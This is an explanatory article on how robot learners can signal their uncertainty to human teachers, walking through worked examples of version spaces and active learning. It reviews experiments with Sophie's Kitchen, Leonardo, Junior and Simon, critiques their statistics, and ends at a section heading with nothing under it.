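# Showing a robot learner's uncertainty to its human teacher: how much detail helps and when it confuses

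## What a robot learner can be unsure of, and what it can show

Robots can learn tasks from ordinary people as well as from programmers. A person gives examples, demonstrates a movement, rewards a good attempt or answers a question, and a learning algorithm turns that input into a rule or a skill. The *robot learner* is the machine, or the software agent that stands in for one in many experiments. The *teacher* is the person who instructs and oversees it, usually someone with no training in machine learning. A *transparency mechanism* is any signal the learner uses to show its teacher what it has and has not yet learned, such as a shrug, a glance, a slow movement, a question, a bar graph or a number. Many of the controlled experiments on these signals date from 2006 to 2021 and used robots that are now long out of date, but the problem is still open, and several groups published new experiments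 on it in 2026.

### Why the teacher needs to know

The teacher has to choose the next example, spot errors before correcting them, and decide when to stop. A good choice of example depends on what the learner still has wrong. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) calls it dangerous to overestimate the learner, because the teacher then stops too early and the robot never sees the examples it lacks. Stopping too late only wastes time. Some tasks are impossible for a given robot to learn, for instance because it cannot sense the property that matters. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a signal from the robot is still useful then, because it lets the teacher find this out.

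The teacher makes all of these decisions using a *mental model*, a picture of what the learner knows and how it learns. Much of that picture comes from watching the robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error and asked how they would help. One robot was learning to clean a floor, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. People responded to behaviour they had seen, such as an arm that missed the box or a route that had improved, and some chose to leave the robot alone once it was doing well. A robot that learns from examples gives the teacher less to watch, because the teacher acts while the robot observes.

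People teach robots poorly without help. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) ran two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, and found that evaluation and feedback raised teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% over unguided teaching.

### Learning "red" from two examples

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, gives a toy example in which a robot has to learn which objects belong to a category. Each object has a colour (red, green, yellow or blue), a shape (square, triangle or circle) and a size (small or large), which makes 24 possible objects. The teacher has "red" in mind, so shape and size are irrelevant. The learner assumes only that members of the category share one or more attributes, as in "green" or "small and circle". All the rules it considers possible form its *hypothesis space*.

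The teacher puts down a small red circle and says yes. Seven rules fit: red; small; circle; red and small; red and circle; small and circle; red, small and circle. Next the teacher puts down a small green circle and says no. Any rule that leaves out red would have let the green circle in, so three rules drop out and four remain:

- red
- red and small
- red and circle
- red, small and circle

These four are the *version space*, the hypotheses that best fit the examples so far. Traditionally, a version space includes only hypotheses that fit every example. Cakmak and colleagues' robot instead kept the hypotheses that fit the most examples, so that it could recover from a wrong label.

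Now the teacher holds up a large red square and asks whether it belongs. The learner treats the four hypotheses as a committee and counts +1 for each yes and −1 for each no. "Red" votes yes. The other three require a small object, a circle or both, and vote no. The average vote is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, so the learner leans towards no, with a *confidence* of 0.5. Confidence here is the average vote without its sign: 1 if the hypotheses are unanimous, 0 if they split evenly. (The definition that Cakmak and colleagues give in words, the distance between the majority label and the average label, would run the other way if taken literally. Their worked examples fit the version used here.)

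Confidence measures only how much the surviving rules agree. The learner is wrong about the large red square, which does belong to the category. It could even be wrong with confidence 1 if its hypothesis space did not include the true rule.

The hypotheses correctly agree that the 18 objects of other colours are out and that the small red circle is in. They split two against two on the large red circle, the small red square and the small red triangle, and most of them are wrong about the large red square and the large red triangle. So 19 of the 24 objects would be *uninformative examples*, which rule out none of the remaining hypotheses, and a teacher who picks at random will choose one about four times in five. A teacher who tests the robot on a few green and blue objects will get only right answers, and may well decide that the lesson is over.

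Robots that learn what a person wants face the same problem. Their hypotheses are *reward functions*, which score actions or outcomes by how much the person wants them. Such a robot typically keeps a probability distribution over these functions instead of a list of them.

### The same state at four levels

After those two examples, the learner could print all four hypotheses, say "colour matters, but I am unsure about size and shape", answer "probably not" about the large red square, or shrug. Each response accurately reports the same internal state. They differ in *level of abstraction*, the kind of thing that the signal describes: the whole hypothesis space, a feature, a single prediction, or a general state such as "unsure".

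*Amount of detail* is a separate matter. It is how much information a signal carries at a given level, and a designer can turn it up or down without changing the level:

| What the signal describes | Less detail | More detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole hypothesis space | "Four rules are still possible" | The list of the four rules |
| Features | "Colour matters, but I am unsure about size and shape" | "All four rules require red, two require small, two require circle" |
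| One prediction (the large red square) | "Probably not" | "No, with confidence 0.5" |
| General state | A shrug | "I am certain about 19 of the 24 objects" |

More detail does not make up for reporting uncertainty at an unhelpful level. "I am certain about 19 of the 24 objects" is far more precise than a shrug, but the teacher still has to guess which five are in doubt. The complete list of remaining rules leaves nothing out, but it is readable only because this case is tiny. With six features instead of three, one positive example leaves 63 rules by the same count.

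Existing systems express uncertainty at different levels. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tests a software learner that works out a rule for sorting cards and makes statements about features, such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color". It says "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" depending on how far its belief has narrowed, which gives three grades of detail at one level. Each statement covers only one part of the rule, to keep the teacher's reasoning manageable. The robot in Huang and colleagues' study signals a single prediction by looking at the bin where it expects the teacher to put an object.

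How much detail people want seems to vary with the task. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of an assistive robot that displayed its guess about their goal in either a sparse or a rich form. Their preference depended on how complex the task was. The robot was inferring a goal from moment to moment, not learning a lasting rule, so the result applies only loosely to teaching.

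### One example or two

Suppose the teacher hears "colour matters, but I am unsure about size and shape". The teacher knows that neither size nor shape counts, and can settle both with one object that is red but neither small nor a circle. Labelling the large red square "yes" rules out every remaining rule except "red", so this one extra example ends the lesson.

If the robot answers "probably not" and the teacher corrects it, the result can be the same, but only because the teacher happened to ask about the large red square. If the teacher had asked about a blue square, the robot would have correctly given a firm no, and the teacher would have learned nothing about the gaps. After a shrug, the teacher knows that something is missing but has to search for it.

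The learner could also choose which examples it wants labelled, which is called *active learning*. Each request is a *query* (in other settings a query may ask for a demonstration or a preference). A common method, query by committee, picks the object on which the hypotheses split most evenly. The large red circle is one such object, because two hypotheses include it and two exclude it. The teacher says yes, which leaves "red" and "red and circle". A query about the small red square then distinguishes between them. This takes two examples, one more than the well-informed teacher needed.

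The learner doesn't ask about the large red square straight away because it doesn't know what the answer will be. Information can be measured in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. If the four rules are equally likely, the answer is yes with probability 1/4, which removes three rules and gains the learner 2 bits. The answer is no with probability 3/4, which removes only one rule and gains about 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81 bits, whereas a question that splits the rules evenly always gains 1 bit. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) show in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that no way of choosing yes-or-no queries can average more than one bit per query. A teacher who knows the target can exceed this limit by choosing the large red square, knowing that it will remove three of the four rules.

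The gap can be much wider than two to one. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs about 1,000 examples if they are chosen at random, about 10 if it chooses each query to halve the remaining interval, and 2 if a teacher places one just to each side of the cut-off.

All of this depends on the teacher knowing what the learner is still unsure of. A teacher who wrongly thinks the robot is unsure about colour will waste a turn showing it a large blue square. Mirenzi and Admoni measured this kind of waste in simulations where four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons. They counted the rounds the learner needed, per feature of the reward function, to reach a fixed standard. A learner that chose its own queries needed about 1.6. With teachers who had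 perfect knowledge of the learner, it needed about 0.8, and with teachers whose knowledge was out of date, about 1.1. When the learner opened each teacher's turn with a statement chosen to correct that outdated knowledge, the figure fell to about 0.95.

So even the out-of-date teachers did better than the learner's queries, but these teachers were simulated and chose the best example given what they believed about the learner. Real people are less reliable. In an experiment with 101 participants, the corrective statements improved what the robot had learned by the end, compared with no statements and with plain summaries of the learner's belief. The effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). The published analysis leaves out the sessions in which the learner asked the questions, so we can't tell from it whether human teachers also do better than the learner's queries.

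### From a signal to better teaching

A signal helps only if the teacher notices it, reads it as the designer intended, correctly infers what the learner knows, and then teaches better than they would have without it.

A shrug can fail at each of these points. A teacher looking down at the table misses it. Another mistakes it for indifference. A third recognises it as doubt but thinks the robot is having trouble with colour, and brings out more green circles. Even a teacher who realises that size and shape are the problem may pick the small red square, which leaves the robot unsure about size.

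Researchers can test the early steps separately. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a simulated robot that helps a person move towards a goal it has to infer. When the robot moved normally, people identified the goal it had inferred in 54 of 100 trials. When it moved to make that goal obvious, they succeeded in 96 or 99 of 100, depending on the strength of the effect. This is good evidence that people can read the signal, but not that reading it would make them better teachers. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that people do not necessarily interpret a robot's feedback correctly. In a pilot study with the humanoid robot Simon, for example, most teachers misread the gestures it used to ask for particular objects. A misread signal may be worse than none. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni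 (2025) argue in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* that confusing feedback creates or sustains false beliefs about the learner.

The inference can also go wrong because the teacher misunderstands how the robot learns. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle with tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. One teacher wanted to show that the three tokens should differ in both colour and shape, but laid out two circles and a square, so the robot learned only the colour rule. Some participants received feedback that compared what they had meant to teach with what the robot had learned, so they could see which part of a lesson had failed. This worked better than no feedback, and better than feedback on the robot's performance,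 which shows only whether a lesson failed.

### What the experiments measure

Studies differ in where along this path they look for an effect. Five outcomes recur:

- Learner accuracy is how well the robot does after the lesson, for instance the share of all objects that it classifies correctly. For a robot that learns preferences, researchers often report regret, the reward lost by acting on what it learned instead of on what the person really wants.
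- Time is the length of the lesson, in minutes or in the number of examples.
- Uninformative examples are a direct sign of wasted teaching. Researchers count them, or report them as a share of all examples.
- *Mental model discrepancy* is the teacher's estimate of the learner's ability minus its measured ability. A teacher who believes that the robot has mastered "red", when it gets 19 of 24 objects right, has a discrepancy of 1 − 0.79 = +0.21. Positive values go with stopping too early, negative ones with needless extra examples.
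- The teacher's liking covers ratings of how enjoyable, easy or frustrating the lesson was.

Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. In the card-sorting study by Callaghan and colleagues, 30 people chose more informative cards when the learner's statements took account of what they probably believed about it, and they rated its feedback as more useful. They also tended to need fewer cards to finish a lesson, though the evidence for this was weaker. But lesson time, people's confidence and how pleasant they found the teaching did not differ significantly. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, some participants found the clearest movements too assertive and preferred a slightly less clear version. And if a robot's camera cannot distinguish red from green, a good signal can reduce the mental model discrepancy to zero without changing the robot's accuracy.

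## Sophie and Leonardo: early evidence that a glance can help

Some of the earliest evidence that a learner's glance can help its teacher comes from *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), Andrea Thomaz's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supervised by the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. The thesis describes experiments with two learners: Sophie, a simulated robot in a computer game, and Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face.

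Socially guided machine learning is also the name of the research programme behind these experiments. Its main idea is that researchers should design for the joint performance of the teacher and the learner, not only the algorithm's. This raises two questions: how do people want to teach, and what can the learner show them to improve their teaching? Researchers are still working on the second. In a doctoral thesis on teachable robots in education, Tarakli (2026) reports that people's positive perceptions of a robot they had taught depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

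### Teaching Sophie to bake

In the game, called Sophie's Kitchen, Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. To succeed, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, send Sophie back to the start.

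The player can't give Sophie orders, but can use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1. Sophie learns from these rewards by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning*. For each situation s and action a, the program stores a value Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

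Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much the future counts. Thomaz and Breazeal used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75 in the first study of *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an article with the same main title as the thesis. Suppose picking up the flour has a value of 0, earns a reward of 1, and leads to a situation where no action has any value yet. The reward raises the value of picking up the flour to 0.3, and a second such reward raises it to 0.51.

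Eighteen people took part in that first study, and all but one taught Sophie the task. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and the instructions described rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done. But 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Leaving it there was not part of any correct sequence, so they probably meant "use this next". The algorithm treated these clicks as rewards for Sophie's last action.

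Thomaz and Breazeal therefore added a separate signal for guidance. A right click drew a yellow square around an object, and Sophie then chose at random among the actions that involved it. Thomaz found that players who could only give rewards needed on average 28.5 attempts and 816 actions to teach the task, while those who could also give guidance needed 14.6 and 368. Sophie did not yet use gaze in either group.

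### How the program computes the gaze

Sophie pauses before each action so that the player has time to give guidance. In the version without gaze, the pause always has the same length. In the version with gaze, the program goes through these steps:

1. It finds the action with the highest value in the current situation, and keeps every action whose value is within a margin β of it.
2. It turns Sophie towards the object involved in each of these actions, for one second per action.
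3. If the player has marked an object, it picks at random among the actions that involve that object. Otherwise it picks an action at random, favouring those with higher values.
4. It carries out the action, receives any reward and updates the value.

Suppose β is 0.05, and the values of picking up the flour, eggs, bowl and spoon are 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.20. Sophie looks at the flour, the eggs and the bowl for a total of three seconds. If further rewards raise the flour's value to 0.65, Sophie looks only at the flour, for one second. The pauses get shorter as the lesson goes on, so the player also gets a rough sense of progress.

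The gaze therefore shows the player which objects Sophie might use next and how many options are nearly tied. The number of near-ties is the only measure of uncertainty here, and it can mislead. The flour and the eggs can go into the bowl in either order, so a fully trained Sophie might still look at both and seem uncertain. She can also seem certain about a bad action. If one mistaken reward raised its value from 0 to 0.3, well above the others, she would glance at its object for a second and act. The gaze also leaves out actions that involve no object, such as turning left.

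### When people gave guidance

Thomaz put the game on the web and collected data from more than 75 people. Each person played once, either with guidance alone or with guidance and gaze. The reported statistics imply that the comparison between these versions used 53 players.

At most five actions were available at any time. Thomaz classed uncertainty as high when three or more actions were nearly tied, and as low when three or fewer were. With gaze, the share of guidance players gave at low uncertainty fell from 85% to 79%, and the share at high uncertainty rose from 36% to 48%.

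These percentages add up to more than 100 because situations with exactly three options count in both classes. The excess over 100 is the share of guidance given in those situations, so it is possible to work out a breakdown without the overlap:

| Nearly tied actions | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
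| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

So about an eighth of the guidance moved from the clearer situations to the less clear ones. Even with gaze, players gave about half of their guidance when Sophie had only one or two leading options.

The statistical evidence is moderate. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained p = 0.015 for low uncertainty and p = 0.027 for high uncertainty. Two-tailed tests would double these to 0.03 and 0.054.

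The design also mixes the effect of the gaze with that of pause length. The gaze version paused longer when more actions were nearly tied, while the other version always paused for the same time, so players in the gaze group had more time to click when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not. Someone who ignored the gaze and clicked at random moments would have produced a similar shift. A version with the same variable pauses but no gaze would have separated the two effects. The shares also depend on how much of the lesson Sophie spent in uncertain situations, and the analysis doesn't correct for this.

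### Did the gaze speed up learning?

Later papers disagree about the outcome of this experiment. Li, Whiteson and colleagues, who studied people training a program to play Tetris, wrote in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015) that gaze made guidance less redundant but did not further improve learning. Huang and colleagues, whose robot looked at the bin where it expected an object to go, wrote that the gaze in the earlier experiment sped up learning by leading people to give more informative rewards.

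The original data do not support the claim of faster learning. In the part of the thesis that reports the gaze experiment, Thomaz compares only the timing of people's guidance and gives no figures for how many attempts or actions Sophie needed with and without gaze. The analysis also concerns guidance, not rewards. The large improvement, from 28.5 attempts to 14.6, came from letting players give guidance at all, which both groups in the gaze experiment could do.

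Li and colleagues are right that the share of guidance given at low uncertainty fell. But the thesis data can't show whether gaze affected learning, because Thomaz does not report that comparison. Both papers cite a 2008 journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal. MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of that article also describes better-timed guidance in the gaze experiment and does not mention any change in learning speed.

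Broad descriptions of the project may have contributed to the confusion. The thesis abstract links transparency to better instruction and, through it, to better learning. The MIT Media Lab project page *Sophie's Kitchen* discusses guidance and gaze together and concludes that a learner designed around people's teaching habits learns faster.

Better-timed guidance would plausibly speed up learning, but the gain could be small. If Sophie already favours the flour, a click on it changes little, so skipping that click mainly saves the player effort. An extra click when four actions are nearly tied is more likely to help. Sophie's looks also take one second per option, so Sophie could learn in fewer attempts without the lesson getting any shorter.

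### Leonardo and the three buttons

The study with Leonardo measured how long people took to complete a task. Each participant faced the robot across a table that held a red, a green and a blue button. They used speech and pointing to teach Leonardo the buttons' names and locations, check that it knew them, get it to turn them all on, and tell it that the task was done.

Leonardo sometimes failed to recognise a pointing gesture or misunderstood a phrase. If it attached a name to the wrong button and nobody noticed, the mistake caused trouble when the participant later asked Leonardo to press that button.

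Thomaz compared two versions of Leonardo. In the transparent condition, the robot looked at the button the person pointed to and then back at the person. It shrugged and made a questioning face when it could not understand a phrase, did not know the object, or heard a name without seeing anyone point. It also blinked and shifted its posture. In the instrumental condition, it looked straight ahead except just before it pressed or pointed to a button, and it did not show confusion unprompted. In both conditions, it nodded or shook its head to answer direct questions.

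Twenty-one people took part. Thomaz discarded three sessions, two because the robot malfunctioned and one because the participant lost track of the task and played with the robot for a long time. That left nine people in each condition:

| Average per session | Transparent | Instrumental | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the whole task | 105 s | 176 s | 0.082 |
| Whole task, at most one error | 90 s | 82 s | not given |
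| Whole task, two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s | 0.008 |
| Time to name the buttons | 57 s | 125 s | 0.086 |
| Naming, at most one error | 41 s | 25 s | not given |
| Naming, two or more errors | 65 s | 250 s | 0.003 |
| Requests to point to a button | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.015 |

The overall difference in task time is large but not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Times varied much more in the instrumental condition (standard deviation 141 seconds) than in the transparent condition (38 seconds).

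When little went wrong, Leonardo's gaze saved no time, and naming the buttons took longer with it. People waited for the robot to look at the right button before they moved on. Without that cue, they pointed and spoke at normal human speed, which was quicker when the robot kept up, but often it could not.

The advantage appeared in sessions with several errors, because people could see a mistake as it happened. If someone wanted to name the blue button but Leonardo was still looking at the red one, they could quickly point to the red button and name that instead. People also learned to keep pointing until the robot looked at the right button, and to lower their hand when it looked back at them. In the instrumental condition, people often didn't notice a mistake until Leonardo tried to act, and by then it was harder to work out what had gone wrong. So they tested the robot with questions such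 as "Can you point to the red button?", which explains the gap between 1.4 and 6.9 requests.

The results fit this explanation, but they come from very few people. The averages imply that six transparent sessions and four instrumental ones had two or more errors, so the comparison of 112 with 293 seconds involves only ten participants. The comparison also groups sessions by their number of errors, which the robot's behaviour could have influenced. The transparent sessions in this group had three or four errors each on average, and the instrumental ones at least six. We would expect this difference if hidden mistakes led to further mistakes, but with only four instrumental sessions, it could also reflect bad luck with the speech and gesture recognition.

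The study also cannot show how much of the benefit came from gaze, because the conditions differed in shrugs, facial expressions and blinking too. Thomaz's analysis of the videos suggests that gaze was the main cause, since people visibly timed their gestures to it.

Leonardo's gaze in this study showed where its attention was, not how uncertain it was. The robot could look firmly at the wrong button. Its gaze was useful because the teacher knew which button was right and could spot the mismatch at once. The shrug expressed a kind of doubt, but not how much.

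Thomaz also built versions of Leonardo that showed more about its learning. One glanced at the teacher more often when it had low confidence in its current task. Another used facial expressions. At first, its face continuously displayed how aroused the robot was and how positive or negative its state was, but this fine detail left it looking fairly average nearly all the time. Thomaz replaced this with full expressions that lasted two or three seconds, such as surprise when the robot met something new and began to form a task around it. The button study did not test whether people could read either kind of signal.

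### Junior asks for help by looking up

After moving to the Georgia Institute of Technology, Thomaz continued this research with Maya Cakmak. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, their 2009 paper, describes Junior, a small robot that learned what happened when it poked or grasped five objects, for example that a ball rolls and a box can open. The teacher chose the objects and put them in front of the robot.

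Junior could act only when the object was in the centre of its camera's view. If the object was too near, too far or off to one side, the robot got stuck. With half of the 14 participants, it then raised its head towards the person and lowered it again. Nobody had told the participants what the gesture meant.

With their normal pace subtracted, people who saw the robot's gaze took an average of 11.7 seconds to fix an error, compared with 13.6 seconds for the others. The difference was not significant. When Thomaz and Cakmak removed one unusual participant from the gaze group, its average fell to 5.9 seconds and the difference became significant. The reported statistics imply that this person accounted for 23 of the 97 errors in the analysis. Thomaz and Cakmak also treated each error as a separate observation, although many came from the same person, which makes the evidence look stronger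 than it is.

The participants' behavior and comments are more informative. Everyone in the gaze group noticed the look. Nobody could say exactly what it meant, but they thought Junior was confused or could not see the object, and they moved it anyway. In the other group, people kept waiting for Junior to move, and two sessions stopped because the participant had to ask the experimenter for help.

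This vague signal was enough, unlike a shrug in the lesson about "red", because there was one obvious thing to try. Thomaz and Cakmak did not test whether the look improved what Junior learned about the objects, but they found that errors became less frequent in the second half of the session and that people responded after fewer looks. People may have worked out where to place the objects, or just learned that moving an object got the robot going again.

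## The Simon pilot: gestures that most teachers misread

A learner that needs one particular example out of hundreds has to communicate far more than Junior did by looking up. Chao and colleagues, working in Thomaz's group at Georgia Tech, tried to do this with gestures alone in a pilot study presented in March 2010. Their robot, Simon, was a humanoid torso with arms, hands, an expressive head and ears that lit up in different colours. Most of the people who saw its requests misread them, and on average they taught less well than two people who saw no signals.

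### Four concepts and 552 pairs

The lesson about "red" used single paper shapes, but in the pilot the teacher put two of the 24 shapes in front of Simon, one above the other. Any of the 24 could go on top and any of the other 23 below, which makes 24 × 23 = 552 possible pairs. Each pair has nine attributes: the colour, shape and size of the top piece, the same three for the bottom piece, and whether the two pieces match in colour, shape and size.

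One positive example leaves 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible rules, compared with seven in the lesson about "red". (The program then removes duplicates. A rule that requires a red top and a red bottom, for instance, already implies that the colours match.)

Each participant taught four concepts:

| Concept | What a pair needs | Pairs that qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House | A red triangle above a square of the same size | 8 |
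| Snowman | A small circle above a large circle | 16 |
| Person | A circle above a square | 64 |
| Rainbow | Two different colours | 432 |

(These counts follow from the definitions. Chao and colleagues give slightly lower shares for person and rainbow, 10.87% and 75%, which would be 60 and 414 pairs.)

The teacher could tell Simon "this is a house" or "this is not a house", or test it by asking "is this a house?" An experimenter entered each spoken sentence by hand, so there were no speech recognition errors. The rainbow concept always came last, and people taught each concept until they were satisfied or thought Simon had stopped making progress.

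### Five answers and a request in three parts

The first signal appeared only when the teacher tested Simon. Simon nodded if most of its remaining rules accepted the pair and shook its head if most rejected it. If its confidence was below 1, it also tilted its head and raised its arms in a shrug. A tie produced only a shrug. Simon could therefore give five answers: yes, uncertain yes, uncertain, uncertain no, and no. For the large red square in the earlier lesson, which had one vote for and three against, Simon would have shaken its head and shrugged. Because a single opposing vote triggered the shrug, a vote of 99 to 1 looked the same as 51 to 49.

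The second signal was a query, which Simon made after the teacher labelled an example. The program looked for the pair on which the remaining rules split most evenly. Simon could not speak in this study or pick up the flat pieces, so it had to ask the teacher to set up the pair. To keep the request simple, Chao and colleagues allowed only pairs that differed from the current one by a single piece, which left 44 of the other 551.

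Suppose the teacher puts a small red triangle above a small blue square and calls it a house. Simon cannot yet tell whether the bottom piece has to be blue. A good query would replace it with the small green square, because 256 of the 511 rules require blue there and 255 do not. Simon would make this request in three parts:

1. It points at the lower half of the demonstration area, meaning "replace the bottom piece".
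2. It looks towards the small squares, one of six groups of pieces around the edge of the table, meaning "take one of these".
3. Its ears turn green, meaning "the green one".

The teacher has to combine the three cues, recognise them as a request, swap the pieces, and then say whether the new pair is a house. That pair is a house, so Simon can discard all the rules that require a blue bottom piece. None of the gestures conveys that Simon needs a label for the new pair.

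The experimenters had told people that Simon knew about the top and bottom positions and the groups of shapes, and that it might try to communicate about an example. They had not described any gestures. (The lead author's colleague Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, her doctoral thesis, describes the request a little differently: Simon points at the new piece and then at the place where it should go, while its ears show the colour.)

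### What people took the gestures to mean

Of the nine participants, seven saw both signals and two saw neither. Five of the seven did not recognise the queries as queries. Their interpretations included that Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered and that its ears had turned red because it was angry. They gathered little more than that the robot needed more examples.

Cakmak writes that the designers had believed people would have no trouble understanding the gestures, but the misreadings are easy to explain. If someone points at a piece just after hearing "this is a house", they could well be commenting on that piece. Simon also used its ears for another signal, blinking them when it was ready for the next example. People may also already attach a meaning to red. In *Expressing Robot Emotion Using Eye Colors, Pupil Sizes, Eye Direction*, Tärning, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2025) showed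 people pictures of a humanoid robot with different eye colours and found that they strongly associated red with anger. The study tested eyes in pictures rather than ears in a lesson, but its result makes the angry reading less surprising.

The same five people did understand the shrug. They knew that gesture from other people but had to work out Simon's request from scratch. This fits Habibian and colleagues' observation that people are good at interpreting robots' nonverbal cues, but that gestures may not be enough to convey complex concepts.

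Designers can test gestures on new viewers before relying on them. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which each participant watched a video of one of 13 robot expressions and rated how curious, attentive or understandable it seemed. Such ratings might not have revealed the problem with Simon's ears, because someone who is sure that red means anger may rate the signal as understandable. A stricter test would be to ask viewers what they would do next.

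### Accuracy, time and wasted examples

Chao and colleagues analysed the participants in three groups:

| Group | People | Accuracy | Time | Uninformative examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the signals and understood the queries | 2 | 93.75% | 20.33 min | 12.19% (one person) |
| Saw no signals | 2 | 79.52% | 24.56 min | 15.63% |
| Saw the signals but misread the queries | 5 | 70.76% | 31.94 min | 29.67% |

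Accuracy here is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of the pairs the robot accepts that belong to the concept. Recall, R, is the share of the pairs belonging to the concept that the robot accepts.

This measure suits rare concepts such as house. Suppose Simon learns that a house is a red triangle above a square, but misses the rule about size. It then accepts 16 pairs, of which 8 are houses, so P is 0.5, R is 1 and the F1 score is 0.67. A robot that rejected every pair would score 0. Both robots would classify 544 of the 552 pairs correctly, so the percentage of correct answers would not distinguish them.

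One of the two people who understood the queries tried to follow every request and did not test Simon until the requests stopped, and Simon learned all four concepts perfectly. The other person worked out what the gestures meant only while teaching the third concept, and Simon then learned the third and fourth perfectly. If the pair's average gives each concept equal weight, Simon averaged 75% on this person's first two concepts, not far above the 70.76% for the people who never understood the queries.

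The signals did not generally help people judge what Simon had learned. The person who followed the requests from the start was confident that Simon had learned everything, and was right. Among the other eight, Chao and colleagues found no correlation between people's estimates and Simon's actual accuracy. Some thought Simon had learned only 50% of a concept it had learned perfectly, a mental model discrepancy of −0.5.

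### Why "more examples" was not enough

Chao and colleagues suggest that the difference lay in who kept track of the lesson. The two people who saw no signals had to take the lead, so they worked through the combinations systematically. The people who misread the queries seemed to assume that Simon was keeping track for them. When they tested it and it shrugged, they gave it more examples. But they had not kept track of what they had shown, so they chose these examples seemingly at random and often repeated information that Simon already had, and almost 30% of all their examples ruled out nothing.

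If this is right, the signals made people plan the lesson less carefully and didn't show them what it still lacked.

The shrug could have helped teachers more than it did. Simon shrugged only when its remaining rules disagreed about the pair on the table, so a correct label for that pair would always have ruled out at least one of them. A teacher who knew this could have tested pairs until Simon shrugged, labelled the pair, and moved on. But nobody had explained to the teachers how the robot learns, and most people take a shrug to mean just "I don't know".

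The five people who misread the queries also took 42% longer than the other four participants but needed only 14% more turns (each sentence by the teacher or response by the robot counted as one turn). So most of the extra time came from slower turns. They may have spent it puzzling over the gestures. The time needed to watch the gestures can't fully explain the difference, because the two people who understood them saw them too and finished soonest.

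Chao and colleagues concluded from these results that robots should convey "accurate information at the appropriate level of abstraction". Simon's query was about one specific pair, but most people understood only that the robot was unsure. This was accurate but too general to help them choose the next example.

The advice is sensible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it because Chao and colleagues did not compare two equally clear signals at different levels of abstraction. The problem was how Simon expressed the query, and the two people who decoded it found it specific enough to act on. The pilot more directly supports the simpler advice to make sure that people can read the signal. The researchers decided to wait until Simon could speak or move the pieces before running the full experiment, and Cakmak later discussed the failure under the heading "the question clarity problem".

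### What nine people can show

Chao and colleagues ran the pilot to find problems with their design, and they state that none of the results is statistically significant. The numbers were small, and the pilot had other problems too.

They also grouped people after the lessons by whether they had understood the queries. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, explain why this is risky. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but sorting people by something that happens after the treatment can undo this and bias the result by any amount in either direction. In the pilot, the two people who worked out Simon's gestures may have been better teachers to begin with. If so, removing them would leave five weaker teachers to compare with two others who had not been sorted.

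In the unsorted comparison, all seven people who saw the signals averaged 77.3% accuracy in 28.6 minutes, and the two who did not see them averaged 79.5% in 24.6 minutes. The accuracy gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to two, which means very little with only two people in one group.

Even the nine-point gap is uncertain. Chao and colleagues' table gives 70.76% as the accuracy of the five people who misread the queries, but their text gives it as the combined average for those five and the two who saw no signals. If the text is right and the other figures are correct, the five averaged only about 67%. Cakmak repeats the inconsistency in her thesis. Chao and colleagues define efficiency as accuracy divided by time, but their published efficiency figures are four to five times larger than the accuracy and times in the table imply. They may have used the time for each concept instead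 of the whole session. The groups rank in the same order either way.

The pilot also combined the signals with active learning. For the seven people who saw the signals, Simon both shrugged and chose which examples to ask for. For the other two it did neither, at least according to the 2010 paper, though Cakmak writes that this version of Simon could also answer "uncertain". The two people who understood the queries may therefore have scored high because of the examples Simon chose, not because they better understood what it knew. The one who followed every request stopped keeping track of what Simon still had to learn. The other person's improvement after the second concept could also be partly due to practice.

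The most solid result is that five out of seven people misread the queries. It needs no comparison group, although with so few people the true rate of misreading could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

### Naming the gap in words

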